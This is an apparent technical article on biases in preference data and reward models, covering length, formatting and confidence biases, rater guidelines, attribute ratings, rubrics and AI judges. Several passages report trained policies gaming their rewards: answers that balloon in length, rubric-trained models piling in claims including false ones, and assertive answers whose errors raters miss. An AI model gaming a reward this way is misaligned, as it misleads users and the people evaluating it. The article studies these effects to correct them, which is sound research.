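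Preferences also reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues had one AI model label the same set of features in 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and in Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's conversations. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's raters penalised it more than any other feature compared. Neither group is necessarily wrong, because many PRISM conversations are about controversial subjects, where a casual tone can seem disrespectful.

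Whether a rating pattern is an error also depends on relevance. The Community Alignment raters who marked down sustainability were mostly rejecting off-topic material, so their labels can stay unchanged. Adding pairs in which sustainability is relevant would make a reward model less likely to penalise the subject everywhere.

Finally, people differ in which qualities they prefer. In Community Alignment, paragraphs were much less popular than bullet points overall, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists. They estimated each rater's preference using a statistical model that assumes individual preferences vary around a group average. Preferences on this feature varied about twice as much between raters as preferences on any other feature they measured. Training on the majority's choice would give nearly one person in five the format they like less.

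### A rule for deciding

It helps to define an error using a comparison that holds something important fixed. *One Bias After Another* sets the target that length alone shouldn't change the score when correctness is the same, though long and short answers may still score differently on average. For confidence, the paper says a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. By this standard, rewarding confidence is an error only when it puts a wrong answer above a correct one or a confident mistake above a hedged one. Likewise, rewarding agreement with the user is an error when the user is mistaken.

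These definitions work when someone can check the answer. For open-ended tasks, a developer can use careful human judgement instead:

1. Write pairs of answers that differ, as far as possible, only in the suspect quality. For length, make one set in which the longer answer adds padding and another in which it adds relevant information.
2. Draw the prompts from each main task, such as emails, coding help and medical questions, and analyse each task separately.
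3. Give the pairs to raters who have the time and reference material to check them. Compare their choices with those of the ordinary raters or AI judge whose labels are under audit, as researchers have done for Markdown formatting.
4. Have each careful rater judge many pairs, so that stable differences between people show up.

The outcome points to a correction:

| Careful raters' choices | Likely explanation | What to do |
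|---|---|---|
| They don't share the preference in the audited labels | Error | Correct the labels or the reward |
| They share it | Useful quality | Leave it alone |
| They share it for some tasks only | Dependence on context | Correct only the other tasks |
| Individual raters consistently disagree with one another | Taste | Let users choose, where possible |

A small test can detect a serious bias. With 200 pairs per task, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. That is small enough to reveal a problem if the ordinary raters choose padding 65% of the time and the careful raters choose it 40% of the time, but too large to tell 52% from 50%.

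Repeated judgements from the same rater matter because an even split is ambiguous. If careful raters choose bullet points half the time, they may all be indifferent, or half may always want bullet points and the other half never. Indifference gives no reason to reward either format, while a consistent division is a difference of taste. Chen and colleagues found that a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate individual preferences well.

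When people differ in taste, their direct requests are a better guide than a general survey. In PRISM, people's requests for shorter or longer answers predicted how they rated length, but their ranking of broad priorities such as creativity and factuality did not. Learning each person's taste from past ratings helped only a little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the best use of personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by 0.13 percentage points.

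Agreement among raters doesn't make a preference acceptable, however. Arena voters strongly marked down refusals, and Movva and colleagues found that many of the rejected answers had correctly declined harmful requests. Even if careful raters shared that preference, the developer could still override it because complying with such requests could hurt other people.

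## Rewriting the instructions and choosing the raters

If careful raters reject a preference that ordinary raters keep rewarding, the developer can give the ordinary raters better instructions or recruit different people. Both corrections affect only new labels, so old labels stay biased unless someone judges those pairs again.

### What guidelines contain

Annotation guidelines are written rules for raters that define a good answer, set out which qualities take priority when they conflict, and explain the rating scale. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a company that supplies raters, the rater ranks answers by "helpfulness, accuracy, and harmlessness — in that order" and explains any trade-offs. The ranking rules don't mention length, formatting or tone. Some of the wording may favour long answers, because an accurate answer must include "all relevant information" and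 raters who write their own prompts should "encourage detailed responses".

Nvidia's guidelines are far more detailed. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published them in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, along with a dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs. Raters weigh overall helpfulness first, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity. In one example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. An answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city ranks above one with the wrong winner, because the user asked who won.

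Helpfulness is a vague criterion to put at the top, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. A developer who wants correctness to outweigh presentation should list correctness first.

Under Nvidia's rule on length, verbosity should usually have "no direct impact on preference ranking". Raters mark padding down as a lack of clarity and missing information as a lack of correctness. If two answers are otherwise tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one. This is more useful than telling raters that longer isn't better, because it separates padding from useful detail.

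Another rule is relevant to confidence and sycophancy. When a question rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the answer that addresses the mistake or the uncertainty. However, the guidelines also encourage the preference for formatting that many audits find. Raters should generally favour answers that are "more readable due to their formatting", and a major difference in formatting is enough to mark one answer as much better. A developer whose data contains too many headings would need to narrow that rule, for example to formatting that the user requested or that helps a reader find something in a long answer.

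Guidelines also cover how raters check facts. Nvidia's raters could use a search engine but not AI tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required a search for any task that involved checking facts, and let raters consult AI assistants provided the rater made the final judgement. Consulting an assistant can speed up checking, but it may also carry the assistant's biases into the human labels.

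Nvidia's raters had to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words, so an auditor can read their reasons as well as their labels. In a keyword count by Wang and colleagues, 49% of the justifications used words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and 31% used words related to length or detail. Raters may not know the real reasons for their choices, so the counts reflect what they believed they were rewarding.

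Finally, the guidelines determine how raters handle two answers that seem equal. The Nvidia scale has no tie option, so raters must mark one answer as at least slightly better unless both are too poor to rank. If the answers are equal in substance, raters can only choose by style. Such choices are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer in 74% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" but only 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". Allowing ties or dropping the weakest preferences removes many of these choices but leaves fewer pairs for training.

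### Confident answers and missed errors

Ranking correctness first helps only if raters notice mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides them. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to write some "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" and others "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

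| Tone of the answers | Share that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Share that researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. Crowdworkers also missed more cases in which an assertive answer misrepresented the user's request.

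The crowdworkers already had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 per pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes on two answers and seven types of error. Raters therefore need enough paid time to follow a fact-checking rule. A developer could also have them record the source they used, which would show whether they had looked anything up.

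One weakness of the experiment is that the tone instructions also changed the content, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers' percentages also come from only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so 12.5% and 24.6% are about 6 and 14 wrong answers. The rise in true errors is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on assertive answers is too wide to be due to chance.

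Overall quality scores from other crowdworkers had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. The correlation doesn't establish which caused which, because good answers may sound more assured. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

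There appears to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect with current models is unknown. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a related problem in real preference data. Its method flags suspicious labels by estimating how each label affects a reward model. Among the 100 labels in Anthropic's dataset that it flagged most strongly for length bias, the preferred answer often contained factual errors and the rejected one was more accurate. Because the method selected the most suspicious labels, this sample can't be used to estimate how often raters make this mistake.

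### How Nvidia collected HelpSteer3-Preference

More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Raters of science and math questions needed a relevant degree, those judging code needed work experience as software engineers, and those judging responses in languages other than English had to be fluent in them. Raters for the original 2023 HelpSteer dataset first had to pass a training course and trial assignments. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar course for the new dataset.

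Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The developers kept the three scores closest to one another and averaged them. For example, if five raters gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the developers would drop the last two scores and average the rest to get about 1.67, which rounds to 2. If the closest three scores differed by more than two points, the developers discarded the pair.

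After this step, agreement between raters was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones). Part of that agreement is automatic, because the procedure removes raters who disagree. It can also remove the wrong raters. If three raters prefer a polished answer and the fourth rejects it after looking up its main claim and finding it false, the fourth rater is the outlier.

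### Which changes improved the reward models

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on different parts of the data, all starting from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with one containing an error, and varies the length and formatting of both. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. JudgeBench tests whether a model can distinguish correct from incorrect answers in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding.

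| Training data | Pairs in dataset | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 9,125 | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3, general tasks | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3, science and math | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3, code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
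| HelpSteer3, all except multilingual | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |

The best results were about ten points above the best published scores for earlier reward models. On RM-Bench, much of that gain did not come from the new labels. Nvidia's previous reward model, which used Llama 3.1, scored 70.7%, while Llama 3.3 scored 77.3% when Wang and colleagues trained it on the older HelpSteer2 data.

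Dataset size doesn't explain much of the rest. The science and math subset did about as well as a general subset nearly four times larger, and adding all the other data to the multilingual subset lowered accuracy. A wider range of tasks probably helped on JudgeBench, where the three English subsets combined did better than any one alone, but the combined set was also larger.

The general subset allows the closest comparison of the guidelines, since HelpSteer2 also covered general tasks in English and Wang and colleagues adapted its guidelines for the new dataset. Overall accuracy was almost the same. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by three points, but the prompts, answers and raters had also changed, so none of the gain can be confidently credited to the guidelines.

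In the code subset, the instructions may even have strengthened a style bias. Raters had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles. The answers they preferred were 19% longer than the ones they rejected, compared with 9% for general tasks. A reward model trained only on this subset chose the correct answer 94% of the time when that answer had the advantage in style, and 52% of the time when the wrong answer had it. Wang and colleagues link the first figure to their instructions. The rule about comments is reasonable, since comments are useful in real software, but such a rule can teach a reward model to favour a longer answer even when it is wrong.

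The effect on trained policies was much larger. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against the reward model from the English subsets, using an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several answers to one prompt. The policy's answers became 238% to 279% longer on three benchmarks, even though raters were instructed in the guidelines that verbosity should rarely affect their choice. On one of these benchmarks, Arena Hard, the average answer grew from about 3,000 to 10,200 characters and from 0.6 to 9 headings.

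GPT-4-Turbo's rating of the policy on MT Bench, a chat benchmark, also rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10. Wang and colleagues argue that the added explanations can help beginners and that other readers can skip them. However, an AI judge may also prefer longer responses, so the rating can't show whether the extra text was useful.

A policy trained against the multilingual reward model kept its answers within 5% of their original length, and its MT Bench rating rose to 8.81. The multilingual raters had preferred answers that were only 4% longer on average. The stable length can't be confidently attributed to better labels, because the English policy trained for 430 steps and the multilingual one for only 90, which gave the English policy more time to exploit any preference for length. The multilingual data also came from a different vendor and used different prompts, though the guidelines were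 nearly the same.

### Choosing raters and removing inconsistent ones

The choice of raters depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, in which raters apply the developer's own standards; evidence, in which they supply evidence about what is true or good; and authority, in which they have a say in how the assistant should behave. Detailed rules suit extension, and expertise suits questions of fact. If raters are supposed to represent the public, strict rules and heavy filtering can remove the opinions the developer wanted to collect.

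Expertise alone doesn't remove style bias. The experts in MultiPref favoured verbosity only slightly less than other raters. Bonuses may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI system, and offering extra pay to the top performers made no meaningful difference to the results. Choosing between two long answers is more complex than that task, so bonuses might work differently for preference raters.

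Another option is to remove raters whose judgements seem unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM rater had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

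It is unclear what the 18.6% figure measures. In the simulation behind it, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 labels changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The figure could be the 17 changes out of roughly 91 prompts, or all 28 changes out of roughly 150. If it combines both counts, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of labels (17 of 150). Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because the simulation didn't include a randomly chosen half for comparison.

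The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, relative to how much they vary in general, and doesn't compare the rater's scores for the same prompt. A rater who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for dangerous instructions can therefore look less consistent than one who marks the whole theme as harmful. This could partly explain why the more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The changed labels aren't necessarily more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

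A rater can be consistent and still have a style bias, for example by always picking the longer answer. Suppose that, given two equally good answers, half the raters choose at random and the other half pick the longer one 70% of the time. Together they pick the longer one 60% of the time. Removing the random raters makes the labels more consistent but raises that rate to 70%.

Filtering is still useful for finding raters who aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a developer has to measure inconsistency during the work. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before an item reappears. In their example, five raters repeat about 100 items each, which adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The minimum gives only a rough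 measure, since a rater who truly agrees with themselves 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who chooses at random, but not to rank ordinary raters. To catch style bias as well, the developer could include pairs in which the longer or more confident answer is known to be worse.

### Testing new guidelines on the same pairs

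No published experiment appears to have collected labels for the same pairs under old and new guidelines and then trained a separate model on each set of labels. The effect of better instructions on what a model writes is therefore unknown, although several studies have tested part of the process.

Hosking and colleagues had two groups of people rate the overall quality of the same answers. One group used its own criteria, while the other first went through the checklist of errors. The second group's scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error, which suggests that the checklist changed what people rewarded. But that group also marked the errors, so someone who disliked an answer might have marked more errors in it and scored it lower, which would raise the correlation even if the checklist had no effect. This is plausible because raters in the study marked off-topic answers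 as less factual even when the facts hadn't changed.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested instructions more directly, in tasks that involve a series of decisions instead of a single written answer. The researchers tried to get people to choose according to a particular rule, either by training them or by changing only the wording of the question. The new wording had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

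Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the effect on a reward model. Adding ordinary human labels to the training data improved their reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also had a list of desirable qualities and a guideline written for each pair, and 3.2 points with what appears to be the full protocol, including fact checks. The same raters labeled different pairs each time, so the pairs may explain some of the difference. In addition, the scores measure general accuracy, which can rise while a preference for length or confidence remains.

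A developer could run the missing experiment at modest cost by randomly assigning raters from one pool to the old or new guidelines and giving both groups the same pairs. Each group would need to make about 600 judgements to detect a fall from 60% to 52% in how often raters choose the longer of two equally good answers. Training would require many more labels from each group. The developer would then train one policy on each group's labels, with the same settings and number of steps, and compare the length, confidence and accuracy of the two policies' answers.

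## Rating separate attributes instead of one overall preference

When asked for one overall preference, even a well-instructed rater has to combine accuracy, clarity and length, and the label doesn't record how much each counted. Before HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia tried collecting a separate rating for each quality, which lets the developer decide afterwards how much each should count.

### Five ratings for every answer

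Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 raters score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is how useful the answer is overall.
- Correctness covers factual accuracy and whether the answer includes everything the prompt requires.
- Coherence is clarity and consistency, without repetition.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert.
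- Verbosity is how long or detailed the answer is, given what the prompt asked for.

A higher score is better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while complexity and verbosity only describe the answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applied the same scheme to 21,362 answers, two for each prompt, with at least three raters per answer instead of one.

The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and predicts all five ratings. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the human rating, a method called regression. A Bradley-Terry model instead learns from which of two answers was preferred. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to separate length from quality.

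### Setting the price of verbosity

The developer turns the five predictions into one reward by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. A negative weight on verbosity lowers the reward for longer answers. The table uses the weights that Wang and colleagues published for their largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and an example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and a yes-or-no question about whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. One answer is "No", and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

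| Attribute | Weight | Rating of "No" | Rating of the full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total without verbosity** | | **6.00** | **6.17** |
| **Total with verbosity** | | **6.00** | **5.51** |

If the reward model predicted these ratings exactly, the full sentence would win by 0.17 without the verbosity term, because its higher complexity rating outweighs its lower helpfulness. The verbosity term subtracts 0.66, which puts "No" ahead. Any penalty above about 0.09 per point of verbosity would also put "No" ahead, and the developer can change the penalty without collecting new labels or retraining the reward model.

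Even with the verbosity penalty, these weights can reward length if longer answers also tend to sound more expert, because each point of complexity adds 0.47. An answer that rises by one point on both complexity and verbosity gains 0.14 overall.

Choosing the weights also requires a new judgement. Wang and colleagues searched for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Those weights gave 92.0% accuracy, about one point more than helpfulness alone. Some of that gain may come from fitting the weights to the test. For a smaller, 70-billion-parameter reward model, the same search gave helpfulness more than twice as much weight, 0.65, and verbosity a weight of −0.4.

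Wang and colleagues trained policies using only the smaller model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, so the negative weight on verbosity did not directly affect those policies' outputs.

### Why the attributes don't separate cleanly

A rater's overall impression of an answer can influence the ratings of its individual qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in HelpSteer. With ratings this similar, shifting weight from one to the other will change few rankings. The correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because wrong answers are usually unhelpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the answers were coherent because they came from newer models, so their helpfulness depended mainly on accuracy.

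Separate ratings also can't correct mistakes that raters fail to notice. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers marked factual errors separately and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

Verbosity looks more independent of helpfulness. Their correlation was 0.06 in HelpSteer2, down from 0.26 in HelpSteer, so raters weren't simply giving long answers high marks. But the correlation pools answers to different prompts, so it doesn't show whether raters favoured the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

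After Nvidia removed outlying ratings, raters agreed less about verbosity (weighted kappa 0.55) than about helpfulness (0.79). Verbosity ratings were more tightly clustered, which tends to lower kappa and may explain part of the gap. The definition of verbosity also leaves room for disagreement because raters have to guess how much detail the user expected.

A more serious problem is that the guidelines count an answer as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". In the earlier example about repotting an orchid, advice on soil and a paragraph about Victorian collectors could raise the verbosity rating equally, and a negative weight on verbosity would then penalize both equally. The soil advice might offset some of that penalty by raising the correctness rating, which includes completeness, but only if the rater considers the advice necessary.

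The reward model can also fail to separate attributes that raters distinguish. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave to right and wrong answers. The scores separated the two groups in simpler cases but overlapped heavily in math and code. Reweighting the attributes can't fix a correctness score that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

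### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

After rating the two answers, the HelpSteer2 raters had also chosen between them, marking one as slightly better, better or much better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues released these choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) and used them to compare the two kinds of label. All the reward models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Chat-Hard is the part of RewardBench that tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a merely good one.

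| Training method | RewardBench, overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% | 85.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the penalty for each pair by one, two or three, depending on how strongly raters preferred the winner. With that change, preferences worked about as well as ratings, and combining the two worked best. Finally, pushing the model's parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage of training raised the best score to 94.1%.

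The four extra attributes didn't improve overall accuracy, even though the researchers again tuned the attribute weights on RewardBench. The extra attributes may have helped on Chat-Hard, but differences of about one point could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't measure length bias separately, so it can't show whether rating verbosity reduced that bias.

The preference labels had a position bias, concentrated in the slight preferences. Raters marked the second answer as slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. The second answer won about 56% of the slight preferences, compared with 52% of the stronger ones. Raters may have favoured the answer they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

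Separate ratings had a similar imbalance, with the second answer scoring higher on helpfulness in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. To tell whether a difference in quality or a position bias is responsible, a developer can show each pair in both orders to different raters. If the second position still scores higher when the answers are swapped, the raters have a position bias, because a difference in quality would move the higher scores to the first position.

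As in HelpSteer3-Preference, raters couldn't mark a tie. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of these choices may reflect real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. But the guidelines also allowed a slight preference based on minor differences in clarity or formatting.

### What later reward models kept

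Nvidia largely moved away from the five-attribute scheme after this comparison. Of the five attributes, the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* used only the helpfulness rating, which it was trained on before learning from preferences. HelpSteer3-Preference collected a single overall preference.

Nvidia had hoped that the attributes would stop a reward model from confusing length with quality. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a reward model that learns attribute scores and a single preference score together. Its developers instead expect the preference score to be less sensitive to length and to pull the attribute scores towards better answers.

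AI judges now often do the rating. *AMoPO* (2025), a method for training a policy on several objectives at once, uses GPT-4o to score verbosity on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes a judge prompt covering all five attributes, with a warning that complexity and verbosity are "not targets to maximize". Without that warning, a judge might treat a longer answer as better on every scale.

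### Did separate ratings change what a policy writes?

The original HelpSteer paper comes closest to a controlled test. It used SteerLM, a method that trains a policy on answers labelled with their attribute scores. A user can then request particular scores, such as high correctness and low verbosity. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average length of a Llama 2 policy's answers from 422 to 1,125 characters.

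Wang and colleagues also retrained the policy, leaving out one attribute at a time. Without verbosity, the average answer fell from 1,193 to 1,022 characters and the MT Bench score fell from 7.54 to 7.07. This isolates the effect of the verbosity label, but they had asked the full model for maximum verbosity, so removing the label also removed a request for long answers. The result shows that the label can control length, but not that separate ratings correct a bias that a single preference would have introduced.

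In HelpSteer2, policies trained with DPO and PPO wrote answers whose average length was within 2% of the starting model's 1,514 characters. This is consistent with a reward that doesn't favour length, but the policies' MT Bench scores also changed little, so training may have changed the policies too little to reveal a bias. The DPO pairs relied on helpfulness ratings alone.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the training method affected how long the policy's answers became. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model, which has no verbosity term, with REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew by 27%, from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, and the policy's win rate on Arena Hard rose from 56% to 85%. Training with DPO on the preference labels instead shortened answers to about 1,500 characters. The researchers argue that REINFORCE added useful text, because the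 policy also improved on a benchmark that adjusts for length. However, an AI judge scored both benchmarks, and they caution that the judge may be too weak to assess such strong answers.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of attribute ratings on a trained policy. A developer could test this with the public HelpSteer2 data, which has both attribute ratings and overall preferences for the same answers. The developer would train one policy on a reward learned from overall preferences and another on the weighted attributes, using the same algorithm and number of steps. A third policy, trained with the verbosity weight set to zero, would separate the effect of that weight from the effect of collecting more ratings.

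### From fixed attributes to rubrics

Recent work often replaces general attributes with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. For a question about treating a minor burn, the rubric might require advice to cool the skin under running water and an explanation of when to see a doctor. Each criterion is worth a set number of points. An AI judge marks each one as met or unmet, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total possible. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first two, its reward is 0.8.

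Rubrics make the grading more specific, but they can still reward length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on medical and science questions. They classified the criteria in 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or the answer avoided something undesirable.

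The trained model's answers became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Three strong AI judges compared its medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

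AI judges usually favour longer answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain why they preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the rubrics' contents and the longer answers is only a correlation. They trained each configuration once and didn't test rubrics that put more weight on things to avoid.

These results came from a run with an accurate judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, made the problem worse by giving credit for criteria the answers hadn't met. In the medical run, the share of newly credited criteria that all three strong judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

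*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) offers evidence that rubric judges don't reward length for its own sake. Among answers to the same question, all six judges gave longer ones higher scores, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one model's answers, which averaged about 520 characters, scored no better overall than another's, which averaged about 230. The researchers conclude that the judges reward the criteria an answer covers. Two models are a small sample, though, and if the wordier model gave weaker answers, that could have hidden a preference for length.

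Both findings can be true, because a judge may give no credit for length itself while a policy in training learns that adding a sentence is an easy way to meet another criterion. Rubric training can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it reduced the average answer to health questions from 683 tokens to 364, or to 425 with rubrics written by people. The researchers warn that a model can exploit a rubric even with short answers.

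Rubrics can also inherit bias from preference labels. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when the resulting scores reproduce a human preference and penalizing it when they don't. If the human rater chose a padded answer, the model is rewarded for a rubric that favours the padding. A developer whose audit has found a length bias should therefore correct the preference labels before using them to train a rubric writer. The developer can also add criteria that penalize false claims and irrelevant material, although Mahmoud and colleagues leave that remedy for future experiments.

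## Debiasing the AI judges that label pairs

AI judges have their own biases, which affect how they label pairs. Old labels are easier to fix after correcting a judge than after rewriting the guidelines for raters, because the developer can rerun the judge on old pairs, sometimes for a tenth of a cent each. The corrections range from an extra sentence in the prompt to retraining the judge.

### Which biases the judges have

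Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of prompting or combining AI judges, counting a plain prompt as one of them. The five judges were models released in 2024 and 2025. For each suspected bias, Soumik built 50 pairs in which neither answer deserved to win, and calculated a bias score:

b = share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the feature − share where it picks the other

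The score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count for neither side. Suppose a judge compares 50 answers in Markdown (headings, lists and bold text) with the same content in plain prose. If it picks Markdown 40 times, picks prose 4 times and declares 6 ties, its style bias is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72.

| Judge | Style bias | Verbosity bias | Chose Markdown in a 30-pair check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 97% |
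| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | | | 57% |

Style was the largest bias in four of the five judges. Position bias, measured on pairs of identical answers, was at most 0.04.

To test whether Markdown is simply easier to read, two people, one of them Soumik, chose between the two versions of 30 answers (last column). They picked Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Two people can't represent all users, but the margin of error is about 13 points either way, and three of the judges are well outside it. The bias also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time for math questions, but their style bias for creative writing was only 0.25 and 0.00, respectively.

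The direction of verbosity bias also varied by judge. When the longer answers added elaboration but no new facts, three judges preferred them, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter ones, with a score of −0.12. With 50 pairs, that score could easily be chance, but there is clearly no case for applying one length penalty to every judge. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

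### Warning the judge, or asking it to check itself

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt that names the bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings on three judges and seven biases, with 500 examples per bias. For most of the biases, they paired a correct answer with a wrong one that they made more attractive. In the confidence test, for example, the wrong answer used phrases like "It is definitively established that", while the correct one was hedged.

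They also tested self-critique, in which the judge checks its first verdict for signs of the named bias and decides again. This takes extra calls to the model. Each cell below gives the judge's accuracy with a plain prompt, with a warning and with self-critique.

| The wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is longer | 94.0%, 95.2%, 98.6% | 95.0%, 94.4%, 95.8% | 76.4%, 75.4%, 91.6% |
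| Has more formatting | 97.6%, 96.8%, 98.4% | 95.2%, 94.6%, 97.2% | 91.2%, 90.8%, 95.6% |
| Sounds more confident | 99.0%, 99.0%, 99.4% | 92.4%, 96.0%, 96.2% | 92.8%, 96.4%, 96.2% |
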